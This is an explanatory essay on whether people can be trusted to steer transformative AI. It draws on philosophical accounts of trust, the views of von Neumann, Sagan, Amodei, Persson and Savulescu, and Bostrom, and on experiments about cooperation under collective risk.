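# Can people be trusted to steer transformative AI responsibly?

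## What does it mean to trust people with transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Steering it means deciding how fast companies build it, under what safeguards, for what uses and under whose control, and making sure those decisions are followed. Philosophers, AI researchers and politicians disagree about whether people are fit to do this. Pessimists point to human nature and to present-day politics, with its divided electorates, weakened institutions and widespread resentment. Optimists point to the dangers earlier generations survived and the rules and habits that helped them.

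Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which leaves open what such a system would look like. Dario Amodei gives a more concrete picture in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei runs Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models of the day. By "powerful AI" he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thought at the time that it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. AI like that would almost certainly be transformative, but less capable AI could be too if it spread widely enough.

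"People" also covers several groups that might deserve trust, each with a different role. The public decides which leaders and products succeed by voting, buying and protesting. Elected governments write the laws. Officials, including regulators, soldiers and intelligence officers, apply those laws and need technical knowledge that voters don't. Company leaders choose what to train and when to release it, often before anyone outside the company knows. Rival states steer only their own AI, but their choices limit what everyone else thinks is safe to do. Someone can reasonably trust one of these groups and distrust another, so an overall judgment of humanity is less informative than it seems.

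### Trust, reliance, prediction and hope

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people, which means counting on their good will, from merely relying on them. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, for example, customers can rely on would-be poisoners' fear of the new security guards without trusting anyone. Broken trust can leave people betrayed, whereas Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would only have been disappointed if he had slept in. Baier's working definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". By that standard, there is little trust between states that hold back because each fears the other's retaliation.

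Predicting that AI will turn out well requires less than relying on the people in charge of it. A forecaster might give good odds because they expect the technology to be easy to control, even if they have a low opinion of everybody in charge. Hope requires even less than prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a borderline case called "therapeutic trust", in which parents leave teenagers in charge of the house, believing they may well abuse the privilege, in the hope that being treated as responsible will make them so. That can be wise with a house, but it is much harder to defend when the first serious abuse might be permanent.

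Baier also argued that trust is a relation between three things, in which A trusts B with C. B gets some discretion over how to look after C, but no licence to look after anything else. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would be nicer in purple and starts painting. The babysitter means well but has still acted in an untrustworthy way. This matters a good deal for AI because company founders often have large and apparently sincere ambitions for mankind, and customers who trust a firm to make a safe product have not also trusted it to redesign the economy.

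In a passage of his 2002 book reproduced by InterPARES Trust, the political theorist Russell Hardin describes a trustworthy person as someone who wants a relationship to continue and so has a selfish reason to take the other side's interests into account. He called this encapsulated interest. It does not require good will, which is a lot to expect from strangers who run companies and ministries, and it fits politicians who want re-election and firms that want repeat business.

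The standard objection to Hardin's account, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff decently only because he wants them around to daydream about. He is reliable up to a point, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. He looks after their interests only as far as he must to keep them. AI companies could behave similarly, since a customer can tell whether a chatbot gives good answers but not whether its maker skipped a safety test. Hardin's account also works only while the stronger party needs the weaker one. Amodei observes that autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits. A ruler with obedient machines would not need those people's cooperation.

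Hardin came to think that government could work without citizens' trust. Möllering (2013) replied in *Trust without knowledge?* that trust in government may be overrated, but that calling it impossible or unnecessary is an overstatement.

In her part of *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing for the British Academy, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that "more trust" is a foolish aim. Bernie Madoff's clients trusted him for almost two decades, and he took billions of dollars from them. She argued instead for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, which require judging honesty, competence and reliability in the specific matter at hand. She was sceptical that transparency would achieve this, because it only puts material in the public domain, where most people lack the time or knowledge to assess it. For example, a frontier AI developer can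 publish hundreds of pages of test results without making an ordinary legislator any better able to judge whether to trust it.

### What would justify it

These accounts suggest a workable standard. People are trustworthy if they have the competence, motives and accountability that would make trusting them correct, and trust is justified when there is evidence of all three. Madoff was competent but lacked decent motives, while a well-meaning regulator who cannot read the test results lacks competence. Baier, in *Trust*, her later Tanner Lectures, put competence next to good will because people give others discretion in the belief that they have both.

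Accountability fits less easily into an account of trust than competence and motive do, because many philosophers hold that monitoring and constraining someone is an alternative to trusting them. That seems right between friends, but it is less convincing for institutions that hold power for decades while their leaders change. Audits, courts and elections supply much of the evidence about these institutions' competence and motives, and they limit the damage when either fails. A company therefore gives outsiders a reason to trust it when it welcomes inspection, but not when it asks for trust instead.

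Justified trust is also different from trust that turns out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the person trusted is trustworthy. Trust can have either quality without the other. Societies might manage AI well even though nobody in 2026 had good reason to expect it, or fail after showing every sign of competence. People who argue about human nature and AI often confuse whether things will go well with whether trust is justified now.

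Finally, deciding whether to trust someone always means comparing them with the alternatives. Baier explains that people take the risk of trusting others because nobody can look after everything they care about alone, so they have to put others in a position to do harm. With AI, people can avoid trusting one group only by trusting another. A worldwide halt needs enforcers with the right to inspect large computing sites. A single international authority would hold enormous power itself. Leaving matters to the market means trusting company leaders and their customers, and letting AI systems decide means trusting machines that those same companies built. A low opinion of people in general therefore counts against nearly every option and is not enough to choose between them.

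### Power and wisdom, from 1955 to 2026

The worry that human power is outrunning human wisdom is far older than modern AI. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and then sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave an early and unusually careful version of it in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). According to The Free Press, *Fortune* magazine had asked eminent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, and most described a fabulous future, while von Neumann wrote about a crisis.

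Von Neumann argued that industry had sped everything up since the eighteenth century. But human reaction times and habits fix how long most undertakings take, so people used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, over wider areas. That was tolerable while there was more room to expand into and political units kept growing to match. By the 1940s the room was running out, and the environment for technology had become "both undersized and underorganized". He thought the globe was "dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable" for the explosive power he expected people to have by 1980.

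Von Neumann attributed the crisis to the way technology relates to geography and political organization, so even sensible people would face it. He wrote that it "does not arise from accidental events or human errors". He was mildly hopeful about people themselves. In his conclusion, which appears in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, the most hopeful answer he gave was that the species had faced similar tests before and appeared to have a "congenital ability to come through", with more or less trouble. He declined to offer a recipe and said only that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence. In a related passage, which appears in the later blog post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he warned against looking for automatic safeguards. He thought that only relative safety was possible, and that it lay in "an intelligent exercise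 of day-to-day judgment".

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) asked in *Pale Blue Dot*, "Can we humans be trusted with civilization-threatening technologies?" He thought humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise. He imagined intelligent creatures on many planets discovering science, and with it the means to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what may be done and survive, and the rest perish. Sagan thought survivors would have to change their institutions and themselves.

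Amodei's essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilization how it got through its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei writes that people are about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it. His doubt is mainly about systems, so his view is closer to von Neumann's than the talk of adolescence suggests.

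He argues that commercial incentives make restraint hard. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block answers useful for making biological weapons, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. A competitor can save that money by leaving them out. He says US policymakers have largely rejected even simple measures, such as limits on chip exports, because so much money is at stake. He calls this "the trap", because AI is such a prize that "it is very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints on ...". He regards stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, as untenable, though he sees room for slight moderation. He also ranks the parties he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies.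 He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward to say" in his position.

Yet he ends confident. He points out that thousands of researchers have devoted their careers to understanding and steering AI models, and that some companies have said they will accept real commercial costs to block help with bioterrorism. A few legislators have passed initial laws despite an unfavorable political climate, the public knows that AI is risky and wants something done, and people everywhere still resist tyranny. His confidence also rests on a broader belief that in the darkest circumstances humanity gathers the strength and wisdom it needs, "seemingly at the last minute".

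Reporters covering Dario Amodei's essay on the risks of AI pointed out that he runs a company building it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay as much "a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, while granting that Amodei was sincere. Anthropic markets itself on safety, so the warnings help its brand. Amodei's confidence that humanity will pass the test also helps, because if he expected it to fail, he would have trouble explaining why he was still building AI. Quartz described a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital", and took its uncomfortable thesis to be that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Gizmodo paired the worry that humanity may be too immature for advanced AI with the question "When has that ever stopped us?", and added drily that the company would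 go on developing it.

Having an interest in a conclusion does not make it false, and the particular reasons Amodei gives can be checked one by one, but they are weaker than they look. He acknowledges in a footnote that public concern has not yet changed policy. The general belief in last-minute rescue is weaker still. Sagan had already answered it in *Billions and Billions* (1997). He wrote that every generation thinks its dangers unique and every generation has survived, but that this argument lost most of its force once people could alter or wreck the whole planet. A civilization that had failed such a test would not be around to record the result. Amodei's optimism is also conditional. He says the risks can be overcome "if we act decisively and carefully", and whether societies can do that is what is in dispute.

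### The pessimist's argument

Put as strongly and plainly as possible, the case against trust runs like this:

1. Steering transformative AI well takes foresight (acting before the harm is visible), cooperation (among companies and states that could each gain by breaking ranks) and restraint (giving up money or power that is there for the taking).
2. Human beings are by nature short of all of these when dangers are large, distant and shared.
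3. Present societies do not make up the shortfall, because they are divided and distrustful and their institutions are weak.
4. Transformative AI will arrive before that changes.
5. So trust in people to steer it is not justified.

The second and third steps should be kept separate, though people often conflate them. Good rules may lead selfish people to behave with restraint, and decent people may still race each other into disaster if the system is bad. Von Neumann's crisis does not depend on the second step.

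Optimists reject different steps of the argument. Some deny step 1. Amodei complains that many US policymakers see nothing to worry about, and that some deny AI carries any risks. A more moderate version is that AI will develop gradually enough for societies to correct their mistakes afterward, as they did with cars and medicines, so ordinary competence will be enough. Others deny step 2, as von Neumann did when he credited humanity with a congenital ability to come through, and as Amodei does in his last pages.

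The institutional optimist grants that people are selfish and short-sighted but denies step 3. On this view, laws, competition and liability make people behave carefully even if they are not especially good, as with Baier's shopkeeper, who guards the shelves because poisoned customers are bad for profits. The early laws and the companies bearing costs that Amodei describes are evidence for this view, if they last. A reply to step 4 is that people may have more time, since AI may advance more slowly than its builders expect. Amodei proposes denying autocracies advanced chips for a few years so that democracies can use their lead to build more carefully. He also hopes that AI itself, once people can rely on it, will help to anticipate and prevent later problems.

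Another kind of optimist can accept the first four steps and still resist the last, or at least doubt that it matters much in practice. If every alternative also puts fallible people in charge, the useful question is which arrangement would do the least harm, and we can't answer that by showing that people in general are untrustworthy.

An optimist who refutes any one of the first four steps defeats this argument for distrust, but doesn't thereby show that anyone deserves trust. Baier's standard has a strict form, which requires good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, and a lenient form, which requires only that there be no good reason to expect malice or indifference. People apply the lenient form to strangers on a train, and life would be unbearable without it. For a power that might be impossible to take back, the strict form seems right, and under it the optimist has to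 provide evidence of good will.

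## Is human moral psychology fit for dangers on this scale?

The fullest defence of the pessimist's claim about human nature is *Unfit for the Future* (2012), by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. They were thinking mainly of climate change and weapons of mass destruction, but their argument is about human beings, so it should apply to any technology that is powerful enough. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they had already listed AI among the inventions that might put the destruction of life on Earth within reach of millions of people.

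### The case that people are unfit

For most of the 150,000 years or so that humans have existed, they lived in close-knit groups of no more than about 150, with tools that could change only a few acres. Savulescu and Persson, in *Moral Enhancement* (2012), an article drawn from the book, argue that evolution fitted people's moral feelings to that life. Technology has since given people the power to alter the climate and to end all higher life on the planet, while their feelings have hardly changed. The argument goes roughly like this:

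1. It is easier to do great harm than to do equally great good, and technology has made the largest possible harms far larger.
2. People care mostly about those close to them and about the near future.
3. Voters share these limits, so democratic governments will not make up for them.
4. Moral education has had only modest success in more than two thousand years.
5. So people need moral enhancement, meaning stronger moral motivation, and should look for biological ways to get it as well as traditional ones.

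The philosopher John Harris called the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu replied that most of their readers could kill several people on any given day by driving into a crowd, but very few will ever get the chance to save as many, because they would have to be in the right place when a group of people was in danger. Harris's better counterexample was vaccination, which can prevent deaths permanently. They answered that the campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who released a modified virus in the major airports could start a comparable epidemic much faster. They compared a life to a house of cards, which collapses if one card is removed.

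It seems true that a single act can more easily do harm than good, but that doesn't tell us how dangerous people are overall. Persson and Savulescu point out that pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, and that laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. People have long lived with this imbalance. The new danger is what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Societies usually improve their safeguards after something goes wrong, but nobody would be left to do that after Ultimate Harm.

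According to the claim about narrow concern, people feel worse about causing harm than about failing to prevent it, and less responsible when they are one of many who caused it. They can feel for only a few individuals at a time, usually people near or similar to them, and they tend to mistrust strangers. Savulescu and Persson illustrate the result with herdsmen who share a pasture. If one grazes fewer cattle while the others carry on, he goes hungry and the pasture dies anyway, so it makes sense for him to hold back only if he trusts enough of the others to do the same. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by not contributing but all lose if nobody contributes. It gets worse as the group grows, because people trust each other less, cheats are harder to spot and each person's share of the damage is too small to notice.

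This account fits climate change better than AI. Billions of people emit carbon, and most of the harm will fall on others decades from now. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Their leaders know they are among the few doing so, and some of them expect the dangers within a few years. A diluted sense of responsibility and neglect of the distant future therefore explain little of their behaviour. The herdsman's problem does apply to AI, since each company may fear that the others will take whatever it gives up.

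Savulescu and Persson reverse a well-known argument for democracy. According to the jury theorem, if people vote between a right and a wrong answer and each is slightly more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters who each have a 51% chance of choosing correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias towards the near and familiar lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

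Both versions of the theorem assume that voters make their mistakes independently. People who talk to each other, watch the same news and stick to a party don't, so a big electorate is less certain to be right or wrong than the theorem suggests. Whether the majority is likely to be right when the interests of later generations are at stake depends on whether each voter's chance of being right is 51% or 49%. Savulescu and Persson infer the lower figure from evolutionary history and don't measure it.

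### When a few people are enough

Persson and Savulescu also worried that among billions of people, some are bound to want to kill on a huge scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care or wisdom.

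His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his version, anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept this secret for long, because physics students would have worked it out. Nor could they have got rid of all the glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later a nihilist, an extortionist or someone who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

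Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including an "apocalyptic residual" who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

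He describes several ways for a world to be vulnerable, and human nature matters differently in each. In the easy-bomb case, very rare people cause the harm, and everyone else's decency doesn't prevent it. In "safe first strike", a weapon gives an advantage to whichever state attacks first, so fear could push ordinary leaders into war. In "worse global warming", millions of people each do something slightly harmful because they benefit from it. And in an accident like the one some people once feared from particle colliders, well-meaning and well-coordinated people go ahead after careful study and turn out to be wrong. Better morals wouldn't prevent that kind of accident, although better science might.

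Bostrom estimates that if moral improvement halved the number of would-be destroyers, the risk from easy-bomb technologies would fall by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows how many destroyers a new technology would require. It might take one, ten, or several thousand, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Suppose one person in a million is a would-be destroyer, a figure he thinks is if anything too low. That makes about 8,000 people, or nearly four tenfold steps above one. Halving their number to 4,000 removes less than a third of one step, or about 8% of the risk. Eliminating the risk this way would require reforming nearly all of them.

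For problems like global warming, Bostrom considers an act that would be ruinous if half the world's population did it, and asks how large a private gain would tempt that many people. He guesses it may be less than 1% of a year's income. Even a huge moral improvement that doubled this figure to 2% would prevent disaster only if the temptation lay between 1% and 2%. He is more hopeful about rival states, because there are few of them and a more peaceable attitude in even two or three could make a real difference.

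Scientist Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) describes "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nielsen thinks that people will probably discover some if research continues under present institutions, and that AI far better than humans at almost all intellectual work would make this happen sooner. Making the AI obedient would not remove this danger, because it would also obey a doomsday cult. But whether something counts as a recipe for ruin depends partly on the defences in place, so the order of discoveries matters. For example, an easily made pathogen is much less dangerous to a population that is already immune.

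This argument is weak because nobody can know what dangerous technologies remain to be discovered. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned of the costs of relying too heavily on governance. Nielsen concedes that his own belief rests on intuition. He suspects that this intuition varies by profession, and that physicists and chemists have more of a feel than economists for what matter may still make possible. It is reasonable to take the possibility seriously, but the argument provides no date or probability for it.

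Bostrom's general remedies are far more effective policing and far stronger global governance. In the most extreme version, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones whose recordings an AI checks for suspicious behaviour. He stresses that he has left out nearly all the arguments against such a system, the most obvious of which is that fallible people would run it.

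### The trouble with improving people

Persson and Savulescu favor changing people's moral psychology through drugs, genetic selection or engineering, and devices that act on the brain. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), Harris argued that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, since much wrongdoing comes from bad reasoning. He also feared that making wrongdoing impossible would destroy the freedom that gives good conduct its worth. Persson and Savulescu replied that morally enhanced people would do right for the same reasons virtuous people do now, and we don't usually think of virtuous people as unfree. This reply is strong if the treatment makes people care more, but weak if it blocks particular acts.

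Savulescu and Persson raise a more practical difficulty with their own proposal, which they call the bootstrapping problem. The people who would have to develop, choose and administer the treatment are the same people who need it. A critic quoted in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* turns this into a dilemma, arguing that moral enhancement is too dangerous to attempt without an educated citizenry that respects rights, and probably unnecessary with one. The second claim is too hasty, since Bostrom's residual could survive even in the best-educated country. The first is hard to answer, because a government that could alter its citizens' motives might well prefer to make them obedient rather than altruistic.

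Enhancement might also backfire. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that it could make some kinds of malicious agents more dangerous and others less so. A stronger sense of justice might restrain an extortionist but harden someone who already believes that justice requires mass killing.

Biomedical moral enhancement also may not work. In 2012 Savulescu and Persson admitted that the research had barely begun and might never deliver. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) called their proposal "cautious", accepted that social and cultural methods might matter more, and acknowledged that no biomedical treatment exists for many of the traits that worry them. If transformative AI arrives within a decade or two, the early state of the research is almost enough by itself to rule out relying on enhancement. Engineered embryos would still be children,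 and no plausible drug programme would have reached the whole world, so the people who steer AI will have to do it with roughly the motives they have now.

### Does moral concern grow and shrink?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think those motives are more flexible than the argument allows. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they compare human morality to a water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water as they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it does better without any in safe water.

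Buchanan and Powell argue that exclusive morality, which limits moral concern to one's own group, develops in response to signs of outside threat. In their account, people who grow up around infectious disease, scarce resources or violent neighbours become hostile to outsiders. This hostility weakens where such signs are missing and people benefit from trading with their neighbours or marrying them. Buchanan and Powell therefore call concern for outsiders a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only when life is fairly safe and prosperous.

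They draw some of their support from early humans' long-distance trade, which would have been difficult if people had attacked every stranger. They also compare chimpanzees, which live on scattered food and often raid and kill their neighbours, with bonobos, which have plentiful food and are much more peaceful. But they acknowledge that bonobos evolved to be gentle over many generations, and that the earliest humans probably resembled chimpanzees more. The comparison therefore shows how surroundings can shape a species, but it is little evidence of whether the same individuals would become kinder in better conditions.

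Recent history is stronger evidence that culture can change moral attitudes. The idea that every human being has rights, whatever their race or religion, spread much too fast for genetic change to explain it. In their chapter on biomedical enhancement, Buchanan and Powell argue that people who dismiss cultural reform as weak overlook how much it has achieved, partly because people stop noticing moral progress once they have rebuilt their lives around it. They accept research into biomedical methods as one more option, but think that changing the conditions that make people hostile is more likely to work.

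But Buchanan and Powell also hold that wider concern can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. Powerful people sometimes have an interest in spreading that belief when it is false. If AI took away many people's livelihoods, the theory implies that their sympathies would narrow just when countries most needed to cooperate. On this theory, human nature does not make failure inevitable, but the risk of failure depends on how secure people are and how secure they feel.

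Persson and Savulescu replied that the flea analogy explains only part of moral psychology. Parents favour their own children even in the safest societies, so no outside threat is needed to explain that preference. People care more about one identifiable victim than about a statistic, and more about next year than about next century. Persson and Savulescu also distinguish the official morality of rich democracies from their conduct. European Union law requires full regard for animal welfare, yet farms there breed and kill billions of animals for food. Most rich countries have never met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

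They are right that a theory about hostility to outsiders can't explain why people neglect the future, and steering AI depends largely on foresight. Their examples also show that people profess principles they don't live up to, but not that this behaviour can't change. Partiality is dangerous mainly when nothing restrains it, and people can restrain it. A parent who would never treat all children alike can still pay taxes for other people's schools, and people with strong family feeling have built courts that forbid a judge to favour a cousin.

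Buchanan and Powell argue that if we knew exactly how people's moral psychology works now, and how it responds to different surroundings, knowing how it evolved would add nothing to our estimate of how far it can change. Evolutionary stories stand in for that knowledge. A better way to approach this dispute, where possible, is to put people in a situation like the one in question and see what they do.

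### What people do when something is at stake

Manfred Milinski and colleagues simulated a shared danger in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's payments reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If not, everyone lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start.

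Five of the ten groups that played with a 90% risk of loss reached the target. With a 50% risk, one group in ten did, and with a 10% risk, none did.

The payoffs make these results less uniformly depressing. If everyone pays an equal share of the target, each player gives €20 and safely keeps €20. In a group that misses the target, a player who paid nothing can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10%, so letting the target go was quite sensible. At 50% the expected amount is €20, the same as paying a full share. At 90% it is only €4, so every player would be better off if all of them paid. Failure looks bad at that level of risk, yet half the groups still failed, typically by a few euros. Most players in those groups had been willing to contribute, but they had waited to see what the others would do or had tried to pay slightly less than their share.

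Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) later varied the conditions in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*. Groups did worse when some members started out richer than others, and better when players could announce what they intended to give, even though the announcements weren't binding.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what players knew in a game where groups of ten had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When everyone knew that the required total was 150, most groups reached it. When the total could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, contributions fell and groups almost always ended in catastrophe. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. Players who know the threshold can see that their own contribution may decide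 whether the group avoids catastrophe, but when the threshold is uncertain, giving a little less always seems to change the odds only slightly. In a 2014 follow-up, they narrowed the range step by step and found that cooperation recovered only once the uncertainty was quite small.

This finding is among the more worrying ones for AI, because nobody knows at what level of capability a model becomes impossible to control, or whether there is a single such level. The people who build these models disagree widely about it. Research that located the danger more precisely could therefore make cooperation easier, even if it didn't make the models safer.

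People can also punish those who don't contribute, and early experiments suggested that they do so readily, even at their own expense. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter tested how general this is in *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008). Students in 16 cities played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens per round, and every token given to the common project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, which returned 1.6 tokens to the group as a whole but left the giver 0.6 worse off. After seeing what the others had given, a player could spend one token to deduct three from another member.

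In Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished people who gave too little, and contributions stayed high. In Athens, Muscat and several other cities, players also punished people who gave more than they did, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment or out of dislike for do-gooders. Average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Punishing generous players was more common in places with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. Each sample was made up of students from one city, so it can't represent a whole country, and the correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs. Still, the spread is very large for people who share the same evolutionary past. It fits Buchanan and Powell's view better than any theory in which human nature fixes the result. It is also a reason not to expect people to keep each other honest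 without decent institutions.

Students who know they are in an experiment may behave unusually well. Alain Cohn and colleagues avoided this problem in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019). Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries, then left. Each wallet was a transparent case with business cards, a shopping list and a key, and some also held the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees who received a wallet wrote to its owner.

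About 40% of people tried to return a lost wallet when it held no money, and 51% did when it held some. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets holding $94.15, and the rate rose to 72%. Professional economists had not predicted this. The most likely explanation is that people care about the owner and dislike thinking of themselves as thieves, and keeping a larger sum feels more like theft.

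Rates varied widely between countries, with China near the bottom, and that part of the study drew criticism. When other researchers repeated it in China, they found that many employees who never sent an email had kept the wallet safe for its owner, so the ranking partly reflected email habits. The effect of adding money has held up better, and it counts against the belief that people always behave worse when more money is at stake. But an employee with a stranger's wallet faces no rival who will take the money if they don't.

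### Five players and a pool of 100

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment closest to Savulescu and Persson's worry about the future. Most cooperation games give players a selfish reason to cooperate, because they benefit if the rest of their own group does too. Hauser and colleagues removed that reason by designing a game in which all the benefits of restraint go to people who come later and can do nothing in return.

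Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, which are worth money. Each takes between 0 and 20 units. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five players. Otherwise it stays empty and all later generations get nothing from it. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average. A selfish player takes 20 units, and a player who takes a fair share of 10 gives up half of that. Restraint is clearly better for the generations as a group, because they get 250 units on average if each generation takes 50, but only 100 if the first one empties the pool.

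The researchers started 20 pools in which players freely chose how much to take. Most players (68%) behaved well, taking 10 units or fewer. Yet of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only 4 had been refilled. Two were left in the third generation and none in the fourth.

One greedy player is enough to destroy the pool. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total of 60 destroys it. To make up for the fifth player, the other four would have to average 7.5 units, and they can't know in advance that they need to. If every player took either 10 or 20, and 68% of them took 10, the chance that all five in a group would take 10 is 0.68 to the fifth power, or about 15%. A population in which two people in three are considerate would therefore destroy the resource most of the time. Problems in which the least careful participant determines the outcome are called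 weakest-link problems.

The researchers then changed the rule for another 20 pools. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. If the proposals were 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, everyone received 10 and the pool refilled. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

The researchers recruited all the players from the same source and assigned them to the rules at random, so the difference can't be due to who played under each rule. Hauser and colleagues identify two reasons for it. First, a median of 10 needs only three considerate players out of five. With 68% of players considerate, that happens about 81% of the time, compared with 15% when all five have to be. Second, the vote changed what people chose. Some players are willing to hold back only if others will, and under the vote nobody could hold back while a neighbour grabbed. The considerate share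 rose to 88%, which raises the chance of at least three in five to nearly 99%. By this rough calculation, most of the improvement comes from needing only three considerate players, and the rest comes from the reassurance that others can't take more.

This game matters for the argument about democracy because a purely selfish voter should propose 20. In many other games, such a voter would choose cooperation, since it pays everyone in the group. If Savulescu and Persson were right that voters usually choose wrongly when the future is at stake, voting would have emptied the pools even faster. Instead, voting saved the pools because most players were willing to give up money for strangers they would never meet.

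Voting also worked when temptation was greater. The researchers lowered the limit from 50 units to 40 and then to 30, which leaves a fair share of only 6 units each. Each 10-unit cut made a pool about 15 percentage points less likely to survive, but pools still survived far more often with voting than they had with free choice at the 50-unit limit.

Voting failed when it did not cover everyone. In a further 20 pools, three players accepted the median of their three proposals while the other two took whatever they liked. Even if the three settle on 10 units each, the other two can take 20 each and bring the total to 70. Hauser and colleagues used the players' actual decisions to simulate 10,000 pools under each rule. After 15 generations, 84% of the pools survived when the vote covered all five players, and 1.5% when it covered three.

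### From five players to companies and states

These experiments are good evidence that people are not simply selfish, and even stronger evidence that the same people behave very differently under different rules. They are much weaker evidence about how companies or governments will behave.

The obvious problem is how little money was at stake. Hauser and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 50 cents plus a bonus of up to a dollar, so being fair cost about 50 cents. Hauser and colleagues cite laboratory studies that found similar levels of generosity with stakes about ten times higher, which is somewhat reassuring, but those stakes were still only around ten dollars. A company that delays a leading AI model may give up billions, along with its position in the market. Nobody has run, or will run, an experiment that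 gives randomly chosen people stakes that large.

The researchers also excluded about half the recruits for failing a quiz on the rules. Actual voters take no such quiz, and the issues they vote on are harder.

Who plays also matters. The players came from a broad population, whereas the people who run companies and governments have competed for years for their jobs, and that competition may favour those who take 20. Leaders also act for others, so a chief executive who would return a stranger's wallet may still feel obliged to take every advantage for the shareholders, and a minister may think it wrong to be generous with the nation's security. Good character in private life doesn't guarantee restraint in such a role, and may even help prevent it.

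In some ways, the leading AI companies are better placed to cooperate than the players were. The players were anonymous, met once and could not talk, whereas the companies are few, know each other and expect to deal with one another for years. They can make agreements, inspect each other's work by consent, and retaliate against cheats. The people who run them, and their families, would also live with the results of a disaster, whereas the players would never belong to a later generation.

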